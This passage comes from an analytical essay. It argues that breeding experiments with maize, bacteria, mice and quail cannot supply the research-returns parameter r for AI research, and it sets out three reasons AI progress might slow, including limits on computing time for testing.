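Breeding experiments can't supply a value for r in AI research. A similar ratio for the Illinois high-oil maize, doublings of oil content per doubling of cumulative selection effort, isn't stable. Breeders put roughly the same effort into each generation, and the oil content rose at a nearly constant rate. It went through about a fifth of a doubling as cumulative effort doubled from 5 to 10 generations, and almost three quarters of one as effort doubled from 50 to 100. The ratio rose because the early gains were small compared with the oil the maize already contained, not because selection had become more productive. For Lenski's bacteria, the late ratio is about 0.1. These ratios also can't stand in for r because neither the maize nor the bacteria helped anyone find the next improvement.

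The experiments suggest two possible reasons why AI research might slow. Laboratories might have used up the improvements they already knew how to combine, as the large Edinburgh mice used up their useful variation. Combining methods from groups that had worked separately might then restart progress, as crossing the mouse lines did. Alternatively, new ideas might be scarce, as useful mutations are. Extra proposals would then mostly repeat old ones, as they did in the stalled search loops, and faster testing would help little.

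A third possibility is that slow testing limits progress. Promising ideas would wait for computing time, and progress would pick up when more became available, much as the quail began responding to selection again on better feed. A laboratory in this position might measure a low r even if good ideas were still plentiful. The randomised experiment that Cunningham and colleagues want would help to identify this case. If extra computing power greatly sped up progress while extra staff made little difference, the shortage would be in testing rather than ideas.
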